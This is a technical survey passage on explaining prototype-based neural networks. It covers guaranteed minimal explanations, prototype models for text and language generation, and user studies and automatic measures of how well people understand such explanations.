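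An abductive latent explanation (ALE) consists of facts about the latent representation instead. Let $v$ be the image, $c$ its predicted class, $f$ the backbone and $\kappa(x)$ the class the network predicts for an image $x$. A set of facts $E$ is an ALE if

$$\text{for every image } x: \quad \phi_E(f(x), f(v)) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c$$

where $\phi_E(f(x), f(v))$ means that $x$ shares with $v$ all the facts in $E$. This is the definition of a sufficient explanation, with the facts restricted to the latent space. A complete list of similarities always qualifies, so Soria and colleagues look for a subset-minimal ALE, from which nobody can remove a fact without losing the guarantee.

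Their simplest algorithm grows the list one prototype at a time:

1. Start with an empty list and mark every class except the predicted one as a possible winner.
2. Add the most active prototype that is not yet on the list.
3. Compute the worst-case lead over each possible winner, and cross off the classes that still lose.
4. Stop if no possible winner is left. Otherwise return to step 2.

This method uses only sums and doesn't need a solver. It finds the shortest list that passes the test when prototypes must be added in order of activation. A list in another order might be shorter, but it would not give the same simple upper limit on the activations of the prototypes left out.

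Soria and colleagues also build explanations from distances between single patches and prototypes, such as "this patch is 0.2 away from prototype A". One distance restricts others through the triangle inequality, by which no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. For a patch $z$ and prototypes $p_i$ and $p_j$,

$$|d(z,p_j) - d(p_j,p_i)| \;\le\; d(z,p_i) \;\le\; d(z,p_j) + d(p_j,p_i)$$

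The distances between prototypes are part of the trained network, so anyone can look them up. If prototypes A and B are 1.5 apart, a patch at a distance of 0.2 from A must be between 1.3 and 1.7 from B. Its ProtoPNet similarity to B is then between 0.30 and 0.46, even if the explanation leaves that similarity out.

The algorithm for this variant adds patch-prototype pairs, normally the closest first, until the bounds guarantee the prediction. It then tries removing each pair and keeps only those required for the guarantee. In a refinement, each distance places the patch on the surface of a sphere around a prototype, and the intersection of several spheres narrows where the patch can be.

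### How long the lists are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and ran the growing algorithm. The last three columns give the average number of prototypes needed:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy (%) | All predictions | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 98 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
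| Stanford Cars | 196 | 90 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 83 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 82 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | 84 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 72 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 100 | 62 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Only the digits need fewer than ten prototypes on average to fix the decision. On CIFAR-100, the list includes about 90 percent of the network's initial 1,000 prototypes. Accuracy predicts the length of the list better than the number of classes does. The two most accurate networks have the shortest lists and the two least accurate have the longest, whereas the 196 car models need fewer prototypes than the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

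On every dataset where the sample includes wrong predictions, those predictions need longer lists than correct ones, and for cars the lists are more than eleven times as long. This is probably because a wrong answer usually wins by a small margin, which is harder to guarantee. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of the list as a measure of uncertainty. This might work, but they don't test whether the length adds anything to the margin, which the network's scores already show.

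The triangle-inequality variant gives shorter lists on the three datasets of small images. It needs 8.7 patch-prototype pairs on average instead of 41.4 activations on CIFAR-10, 323 instead of 897 on CIFAR-100, and 6.2 instead of 8.8 on the digits. Its lists are longer on the other four datasets. On birds, right predictions need 671 pairs on average instead of 217 activations, and wrong predictions need all 98,000 pairs (2,000 prototypes times 49 patches). Soria and colleagues point out that each activation in the simpler list implicitly covers all 49 patches. Counted that way, the 217 activations become about 10,600 pairs, far more than 671. The variant therefore reduces the logical content of the explanation, but a birdwatcher would still have to read 671 distances instead of 217 activations.

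### Shorter lists from other designs

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that use cosine similarity, Gaussian prototypes, focal similarity or PIP-Net's softmax, and compared five designs. The growing algorithm works for all of them, because it needs only the activations and their lowest possible value. These are the average list lengths, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

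| Network | Birds | Share of all prototypes, birds (%) | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 ± 218 | 16 | 199 | 99 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 95 ± 211 | 4.7 | 257 | 63 |
| ProtoPool | 67 ± 44 | 30.5 | – | – |
| TesNet | 58 ± 156 | 2.9 | 295 | 16 |
| PIP-Net | 18 ± 38 | 2.3 | 135 | 131 |

(TesNet's figure for pets follows from its share, 4.4 percent of 370 prototypes.)

On birds, PIP-Net's list is about a seventeenth as long as ProtoPNet's, at nearly the same accuracy. ProtoPool's list is short partly because the network has few prototypes, but the list includes a larger share of them than any other design's. The order is quite different on the other datasets. TesNet has the longest list on flowers and the shortest on pets, where PIP-Net's is the longest. Soria and colleagues did not prune any of the networks, and removing or merging prototypes would shorten the lists.

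They conclude that sparse, non-negative weights make a network easier to explain with guarantees, and the argument is sound. Suppose a species in PIP-Net has nonzero weights for only three prototypes, and these give it a score of 12. Once the list contains all three activations, the score is known exactly, because no other prototype affects it. The scores of rival species are also limited, since PIP-Net's activations never exceed 1. A rival with four nonzero weights of 2 can score at most 8 on any photograph, so the three activations are enough to rule it out.

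In ProtoPNet, nearly any of the 2,000 prototypes may have a small weight for any species, and some of these weights are negative. Each prototype left out of the explanation can therefore shift the species scores slightly, and in the worst case these small shifts add up.

Soria and colleagues' second algorithm uses this property of PIP-Net. It starts with every prototype that has a nonzero weight for the predicted class, then adds whichever activation most reduces the strongest rival's possible score. This shortens the average list from 131 to 30 on pets and from 135 to 103 on flowers. On birds it does much worse than the growing algorithm, needing 28 percent of all prototypes instead of 2.3 percent. The second algorithm assumes an unlisted activation could be as high as 1, so it has to list many near-zero activations to rule out 199 rivals, while the growing algorithm covers all of those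 activations with one cap.

PIP-Net's softmax makes that cap fall quickly because the shares at each grid position add up to 1. If one prototype has a share of 0.9, no other at that position can exceed 0.1. The softmax is therefore probably as much a reason for the 18 prototypes on birds as the sparse weights are. TesNet's short lists on birds and pets also show that a network can do well without PIP-Net's last layer.

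### Whether most short explanations mislead

In 2025, Soria and colleagues reported that ten prototypes are usually too few to guarantee the decision in the networks they tested. They concluded that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for those networks are misleading, but their results support only a weaker claim.

A few very long lists of prototypes could raise the average for correctly classified cars to 12.3 even if most lists had fewer than ten entries. The standard deviations from 2026 suggest that this happens. PIP-Net's is more than twice its average of 18, and since every list has at least one entry, a minority of photographs must need far more than 18 prototypes and many must need fewer. But ProtoPNet's lists for birds average 314 entries with a standard deviation of 218, so ten prototypes are probably too few to pass the test for most of those photographs.

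However, a list that fails the test may still be sufficient. Soria and colleagues prove that every list that passes is an ALE, but not that every ALE passes. The definition of an ALE concerns images, while the test considers every combination of activations within the bounds, including some that perhaps no image produces.

The lists may be longer than necessary. For example, two prototypes that projection has made identical have the same activation for every image, but if only one is on the list, the growing algorithm allows the other's activation to be anywhere from zero to the cap. The triangle-inequality variant avoids this error because the distance between identical prototypes is zero, but it can't express every restriction that the backbone imposes on real photographs. Soria and colleagues also mention rounding errors in software that calculates distances, which sometimes forced them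 to widen the bounds.

The worst cases can't be ruled out, though. In the penguin example, the beak alone doesn't fix the decision when the prototypes for both species' beaks activate strongly, and a photograph of an emperor standing beside a royal penguin might come close to that. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that faint noise can move a ProtoPNet's matches to absurd places, so images can reach parts of latent space that ordinary photographs never do. Measuring how far the lists overstate what is needed would require searching for real or altered photographs that share a short list but get different labels, whereas the counterexample in the 2025 paper is an invented set of activations.

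Whether ten prototypes out of 2,000 are enough also depends on how the user interprets the display. Ten can be enough to show which parts contributed most, but explaining why no other species was possible requires the longer list.

A question about one particular rival is much easier to answer. Suppose a user asks why the network chose the red-bellied woodpecker over the red-cockaded woodpecker. If other species' prototypes have weights near zero, 20 activations settle the comparison, ten for each species. ProtoPNet's scoring sheet already has this form when it shows all the rows for both species. An ALE's list grows into the hundreds because it has to rule out 199 species at once. The 20 rows are the better explanation for a birdwatcher choosing between two woodpeckers, but someone who has to certify that no other label was possible needs the ALE's guarantee.

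### Prototype networks for text

Prototype networks for text show complete training examples instead of image patches. A language model turns the input into a list of numbers, the network compares that list with its prototypes, and a final layer usually weighs the results to choose a label. The user sees the training texts meant to represent the most influential prototypes.

Even when the list of prototypes is long enough, the texts these networks display can differ from what the network used. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) found two separate reasons for this in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*.

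One problem is how prototypes are chosen for display. Two networks, proto-lm and ProtoTEx, rank prototypes by closeness to the input, without using the weights that connect them to the classes. Suppose prototype A has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 for the predicted class, while prototype B has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 2. The display would put A first, although A contributes 0.45 to the score and B contributes 1.2. Negative weights add a further complication, because a class can then win mainly through evidence against the other classes.

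The other reason is that the text shown for each prototype is only the nearest training text, and the network doesn't use that text's features in its computation. These networks have no projection step, so each prototype is a learned point that matches no training example exactly. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between prototype and text in proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two datasets and found that it was above zero for every prototype. The photographs xDNN shows for its prototypes have the same defect.

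An earlier paper reported that proto-lm's explanations were faithful, based on how predictions changed when prototypes were removed from the last layer or only certain prototypes were kept. Koulogeorge and colleagues object that this tests the prototypes but not the texts that users see in their place. Xie was the first author of the earlier paper, so the objection partly corrects his own work.

Their remedy, Faithful Alignment, addresses both problems:

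- Faithful Retrieval ranks prototypes by weight times similarity for the predicted class, and removes negative weights from the last layer.
- Faithful Projection replaces each prototype $p_j$, after training, with the nearest encoded training text $S_i$:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{S_i} \|S_i - p_j\|^2$$

The second step is ProtoPNet's projection applied to whole texts. Koulogeorge and colleagues tested the combination on three designs, up to five language models and five classification tasks. With proto-lm and ProtoPatient, a network for diagnosis from clinical notes, accuracy rose by less than a point on average. ProtoTEx lost about three points. The table gives ProtoTEx's accuracy on RTE, a task in which the network decides whether one sentence follows from another:

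| Language model | Without alignment (%) | With alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.7 | 53.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 60.0 | 52.7 |
| BART-large | 77.6 | 63.1 |
| ELECTRA | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 81.0 | 81.3 |

The task has two possible answers, so 53 percent is close to guessing. Koulogeorge and colleagues call the losses minor overall, which is fair for proto-lm and ProtoPatient but not for ProtoTEx with the three older models. They suspect that projection causes the loss, because ProtoTEx does not assign its prototypes to classes before training, and a prototype that mostly supports one class may be projected onto a text from another.

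Another possible cause is the ban on negative weights. ProtoTEx, as described, passes raw distances to its last layer instead of similarities. If no weight can be negative, a class gains support as the input moves away from a prototype, so the prototype with the largest contribution may be one that the input does not resemble. Ranking by contribution would still identify that prototype correctly, but it would be wrong to read the result as "this text is like that one." The published accuracies combine both changes, so we can't tell from them which one was responsible.

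Projection also depends on having enough texts to choose from. When proto-lm had many prototypes and only a small part of the training data was available for projection, its accuracy generally dropped sharply, probably because many prototypes were projected onto the same few examples.

Faithful Alignment makes the displayed texts part of the computation, but it doesn't ensure that they are enough to fix the decision. Some of the proto-lm networks have 1,000 prototypes for a task with two classes, so the top few contributions could easily fail to determine the predicted class. The growing algorithm needs only activations and weights, so it should work on proto-lm too, though Soria and colleagues have applied it only to images and leave other kinds of data to future work.

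### Predicting the next word

Classifying a sentence requires a choice among a few labels. A language model that writes text has to choose the next token, a word or part of a word, from tens of thousands of candidates. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built a prototype network for this, called PRISM. Its backbone produces a list of numbers $z$ at each position in the text, and PRISM splits it into a sum of active prototypes and a remainder $r$:

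$$z = \sum_{i \in K} a_i\, p_i + r \qquad\qquad Wz = \sum_{i \in K} a_i\, W p_i + W r$$

Here $K$ is the set of active prototypes, $a_i$ is the cosine similarity between $z$ and prototype $p_i$, and $W$ converts the numbers into a score for every token. Each score is therefore exactly the sum of the contributions of the prototypes and the remainder. In a children's story with the line "it can be fixed with a little", one prototype mainly raises the score of "bit", while another raises the scores of "love" and "care".

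Whether the prototypes are enough depends on how much the remainder contributes to the prediction, which Ley and colleagues measured by deleting it. They used a small model trained on simple stories and varied the number of prototypes that could be active at once. With 8 active prototypes, deleting the remainder raised the prediction error (cross-entropy) by 0.951, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by 61 percent. The fall was smaller with more active prototypes, at 47 percent with 16 and 18 percent with 64. Deleting the prototypes did far more damage in every case, so the prediction depends mostly on them. But a list of prototypes short enough to read still leaves out a substantial part of what determines the prediction.

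PRISM trains its prototypes to stay close to real training positions instead of using projection. Ley and colleagues argue that a prototype should represent a range of likely continuations, whereas one training example has only one next token. The training passages shown beside a prototype are therefore its neighbours, and a separate language model generates the short name that accompanies it.

The PRISM models are still fairly small, with between about 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Ley and colleagues trained them on up to 50 billion tokens. The largest has 16,384 prototypes, of which at most 32 are active at a time. Trained on one collection of web text, it matched an ordinary model of the same size on seven standard tests, averaging 48.95 percent against 48.89. Trained on another, it trailed by 2.35 points after the same amount of training and needed five times as much training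 to catch up.

The largest language model in the work on Faithful Alignment is Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters, but the prototypes only classify texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and generates text, but explains its output through named concepts instead of prototypes. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "prototype" for a small language model with 12 layers. Its prototypes are learned vectors that route information from earlier to later positions in a text, so the model has no stored training examples to show.

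## What people can do with these explanations

User studies of these explanations measure whether people like an explanation, whether they agree that the matched parts look alike, and whether the explanation helps them predict the model's answers or catch its errors. Only the last of these tests whether an explanation is useful, since the first two measure just its plausibility.

### Preference

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each, 950 in all. Most participants had heard of machine learning or knew its basics. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heat maps: Grad-CAM, a common post-hoc method, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small areas of an image.

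Participants liked having explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. On average, they said 6.2 percent for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 percent for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 points of accuracy, well below both figures.

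People also thought they understood the methods better than they did. After the task they rated their understanding at 3.8 on average, where 4 means "good". The rating dropped to 3.5 once they learned how well they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse.

### Clear prototypes, poor matches

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) compared six part-prototype networks trained on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. Online workers who passed a qualification test saw two prototypes side by side and chose the clearer one, or answered "both" or "neither". In a separate experiment, they judged in the same way whether a prototype and the part it matched showed the same thing. The last column of the table comes from a third experiment, in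 which people predicted the network's answer.

| Network | Prototypes judged clear (%) | Matches judged similar (%) | Answers predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW (ProtoPNet with extra loss terms) | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

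TesNet's 95 percent is impressive, but the question was fairly easy. Workers had to imagine someone pointing to the marked region as the reason the picture shows a bird. A head is a good reason to call something a bird, but it doesn't distinguish one sparrow from another.

The similarity results are much worse. Even for TesNet, people accepted fewer than half of the matches, although Davoodi and colleagues had picked the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. ProtoTree came second for clarity but was near the bottom for similarity, so a clear prototype can still be matched to parts that don't look like it.

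Some of these failures may come from misplaced outlines, since the workers saw regions drawn from the networks' heat maps. But TesNet's results suggest that the networks also make poor matches. TesNet had only seven prototypes, one for each group of animals, and its matches were very dissimilar. It still classified about 88 percent of the photographs correctly, so, as with the car prototypes, high accuracy didn't require visible resemblance.

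Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of each match and compared the ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree there was almost no correlation (0.06). The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation in which a negative value would indicate agreement, and they got −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither is statistically significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12), and they conclude that human and model judgements differ. But these p-values are what one would expect from about ten data points, and a sample that small could easily miss a fairly strong relationship.

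### Predicting the network's answer

In the third experiment, Davoodi and colleagues showed people a photograph with its ten most active prototypes and the regions they matched. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence score, scaled so that the most active prototype had 100 percent. People then guessed which class the network had chosen. For ProtoPNet, they were right 96 percent of the time.

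People could predict ProtoPNet so well while accepting only 40 percent of its matches because they didn't need the pictures. If seven of the ten prototypes have the number 37 beside them, 37 is a good guess whatever the photographs show. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can follow ProtoPNet's voting, but it provides little evidence about whether they can follow its "this looks like that" comparisons.

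The voting itself can be hard to follow, as with ProtoPool. Its classes share prototypes, so the display listed three class numbers for each prototype, and people correctly predicted fewer than half of the model's answers. ProtoPool has far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, but this didn't make its decisions easier to follow.

These figures also leave out the hardest cases. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the network gave the same answer with its ten most active prototypes as with all of them. On birds, only 12 percent of ProtoPool's decisions passed this filter, and even with 100 of its 202 prototypes only 39 percent stayed the same. ProtoPNet kept most of its decisions with ten. (Passing this filter is easier than guaranteeing the decision, because the filter ignores worst cases.)

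In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people the prototypes for a class, without any numbers, and asked them to pick the class from ten everyday ones, such as toaster and snowmobile. People chose correctly 98 percent of the time for ProtoPNet and 55 percent for ProtoTree. The task was easy for ProtoPNet because some of its prototypes contained the whole object. ProtoTree shares prototypes between classes, and most of those on its path to "snowmobile" suggested an aeroplane.

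The same people judged whether each prototype helped identify its class. The prototypes that all 15 judged helpful made up 27 percent of ProtoPNet's and 20 percent of ProtoTree's. Unanimity is a strict standard, but the result suggests that people guessed the class from a few good prototypes and ignored the rest.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A person who can predict a network's answer may still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Kim and colleagues tested how well people judge correctness in two tasks, using bird photographs with the species names hidden. In the first, people saw one answer with its explanation and said whether they thought it was right. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct species, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

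| Method | Right answers believed (%) | Wrong answers believed (%) | Right species chosen from four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

On average, people believed about 60 percent of the wrong answers. They were best at telling right answers from wrong ones with ProtoPNet, where the gap was about 20 points, compared with only 3 for ProtoTree.

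Even ProtoPNet's gap has limited practical value. If the network is right about 80 of 100 birds, users would accept about 59 right answers and 11 wrong ones at these rates, so 85 percent of the answers they accept would be correct. That is slightly better than the 80 percent they would get by accepting everything, but they would reject 21 right answers to avoid 9 wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust a model even when it is wrong. Their results clearly show that people often believe wrong answers, but not that explanations cause this, because no group judged the answers without explanations. The species names were hidden, so such a group would have had no basis for judging.

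Grad-CAM's lead in the four-way task also needs careful interpretation, because the percentages in the last column come from photographs that the network had classified correctly. Anyone who could spot the network's choice would also get the species right. When the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM found the right species only 26.4 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, but they identified the network's choice 53.6 percent of the time when asked for that instead. The heat maps helped people identify the network's choice but not judge whether it was correct. Kim and colleagues did not run this version of the task with the prototype networks.

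*HIVE* also had to simplify the prototype explanations considerably. For ProtoPNet, it left out most of the technical detail and concentrated on the matched pictures. ProtoTree's tree has 511 decision nodes and up to ten steps per decision, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants decided only the last two steps. Davoodi and colleagues object that hiding the activations makes the task unlike the network's own process. This is a fair criticism of *HIVE* as a test of the full scoring sheet, but people still could not choose reliably using the matched pictures, which are supposed to make the scores meaningful. ProtoTree's poor result was probably not due to confusion about decision trees, since participants scored 86.5 percent on questions about a simple one.

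### Fuzzy explanations and beer

Fernández and colleagues at the universities of Castilla-La Mancha and Santiago de Compostela tested whether people could catch errors made by their fuzzy beer classifier. They recruited 26 researchers through the mailing lists of fuzzy-systems societies and randomly split them into two groups of 13. Each participant judged four classifications. Participants saw a diagram of the decision tree with the active paths and their membership degrees, a description of what is typical of each beer style, and a sentence explaining the answer.

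One group got the ordinary sentence, for example that a beer is a stout because it is brown or black and has low or standard strength. The other group was also told which of these features are usual for a stout and which are not. The program worked this out from how strongly each word contributed to activating that style's rules on a separate set of beers.

The table gives the number of people in each group who called the tree's answer right or wrong. The others were doubtful.

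| Tree's answer | Ordinary sentence: "right" | Ordinary sentence: "wrong" | With added context: "right" | With added context: "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, by a wide margin | 13 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Right, by a narrow margin | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong, by a wide margin | 8 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong, by a narrow margin | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 |

Fernández and colleagues conclude that the added context helps people detect errors. But it helped only one more person in one task and two more in the other, and they report no significance test. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The group with added context also took longer on the last task, averaging 82 seconds compared with 29 for the other group.

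In each group, 8 of 13 people accepted both wrong answers. With the ordinary sentence, more people rejected a right answer that won narrowly than rejected either of the wrong ones. Still, 17 of the 26 participants agreed that the information was useful for the task. The participants were specialists in fuzzy systems, and the classifier was a small tree with three inputs and words defined by experts.

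A faithful explanation doesn't automatically expose an error, because the model's wrong answers have reasons too. If a beer's colour, bitterness and strength are typical of a lager, the rules will classify it as a lager even if it isn't one. A person can catch the mistake only by using information the model lacks, such as how the beer tastes. The participants in this study were experts in fuzzy systems, not necessarily in beer, and *HIVE* deliberately used a task that most people know little about. So neither study tests the case where explanations seem most likely to help, when an expert in the subject compares the model's reasons with their own knowledge.

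None of the four studies compares people's decisions with and without an explanation. The radiology experiment by Senoner and colleagues did, and found that decisions improved with explanations, but it used saliency masks rather than prototypes or fuzzy rules.

### Automatic measures

Studies with people take time to design, so researchers often score explanations by computer instead. Nauta and Seifert (2023) used a list of desirable properties called Co-12, which includes correctness, completeness and compactness, to review how researchers evaluate part-prototype networks. Schlinge and colleagues turned five of these properties into 22 measures to compare ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. Most of the measures that assess prototypes use only the five most active prototypes in each photograph, since users would normally see only a few.

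| Property | What the program does | What this stands in for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-completeness | Adds noise outside the marked region | The marked region contains everything relevant | PIP-Net best, ProtoPool worst |
| Continuity | Slightly changes colours, sharpness and compression everywhere | The prototype represents a real part, not a low-level trace | PIP-Net best |
| Contrastivity | Compares prototypes' features and where they match | Different prototypes mean different things | PIP-Net best |
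| Covariate complexity | Compares marked regions with the bird's outline and body parts | A person could say what the prototype shows | ProtoPNet has the least background |
| Compactness | Counts prototypes and nonzero or negative weights | The explanation is short enough to read | PIP-Net best overall |

Schlinge and colleagues call PIP-Net more interpretable than ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, but the rankings vary by measure and dataset. PIP-Net's prototypes cover more background than ProtoPNet's. On the NICO animal photographs, about 71 of PIP-Net's prototypes are active at once, compared with 16 for ProtoPNet and 3 for ProtoPool. ProtoPool does badly on birds but is steadier than ProtoPNet under small image changes on both of the broader animal datasets.

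PIP-Net's lead on two of the properties follows partly from its design. Training on altered photographs helps when a test alters colours, and its softmax should help with contrastivity. These results confirm that the design works as its developers intended, but a person might still not recognise what a prototype represents. Schlinge and colleagues also found visible mismatches when they compared PIP-Net's prototypes with the parts those prototypes matched.

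All three networks score low on consistency, which measures how reliably a prototype marks the same body part. Schlinge and colleagues infer that most prototypes cover several parts. This inference is hard to judge because the printed formula averages a prototype's coverage over body parts. If the average includes all 15 parts labelled in the bird dataset, a prototype that always marked the beak and nothing else would score only 7 percent.

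Schlinge and colleagues did not check their measures against people's performance. Kim and colleagues did this for three older measures of how well a Grad-CAM heat map covers the object, and found almost no correlation with people's confidence in an answer and no meaningful relationship with their choices among four species. This doesn't show that the newer measures in the table also fail, but it is a good reason to test them on users before relying on a ranking.

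### Why adoption is limited

The newer edition of *This looks like what?* asks why part-prototype networks are not yet widely used. It covers 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and groups the problems they mention under four headings:

- Prototypes are often redundant, ambiguous or irrelevant, and nobody knows how to find the best number of them.
- The methods have little theory behind them, are difficult to train, and lack a standard evaluation.
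- Researchers have mostly tested them on telling similar images apart. Of the 53 papers, 42 concern images and only two concern text.
- Concerns about safety and practical use would remain even if researchers solved the other problems.

The first problem is particularly serious in medicine, where the networks have trouble capturing the region that matters for the diagnosis. Many of their prototypes are irrelevant, few stick to a single part, and the marked regions can be in the wrong place. Some networks do better, such as a PIP-Net for detecting fractures whose prototypes correspond to types doctors already distinguish.

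These reasons come from the researchers who build and study the networks, and 45 of the 53 papers present methods. The researchers know the technical faults well, but hospitals and companies that decided against using such a network might give different reasons, such as cost or a lack of evidence that it would improve their decisions.
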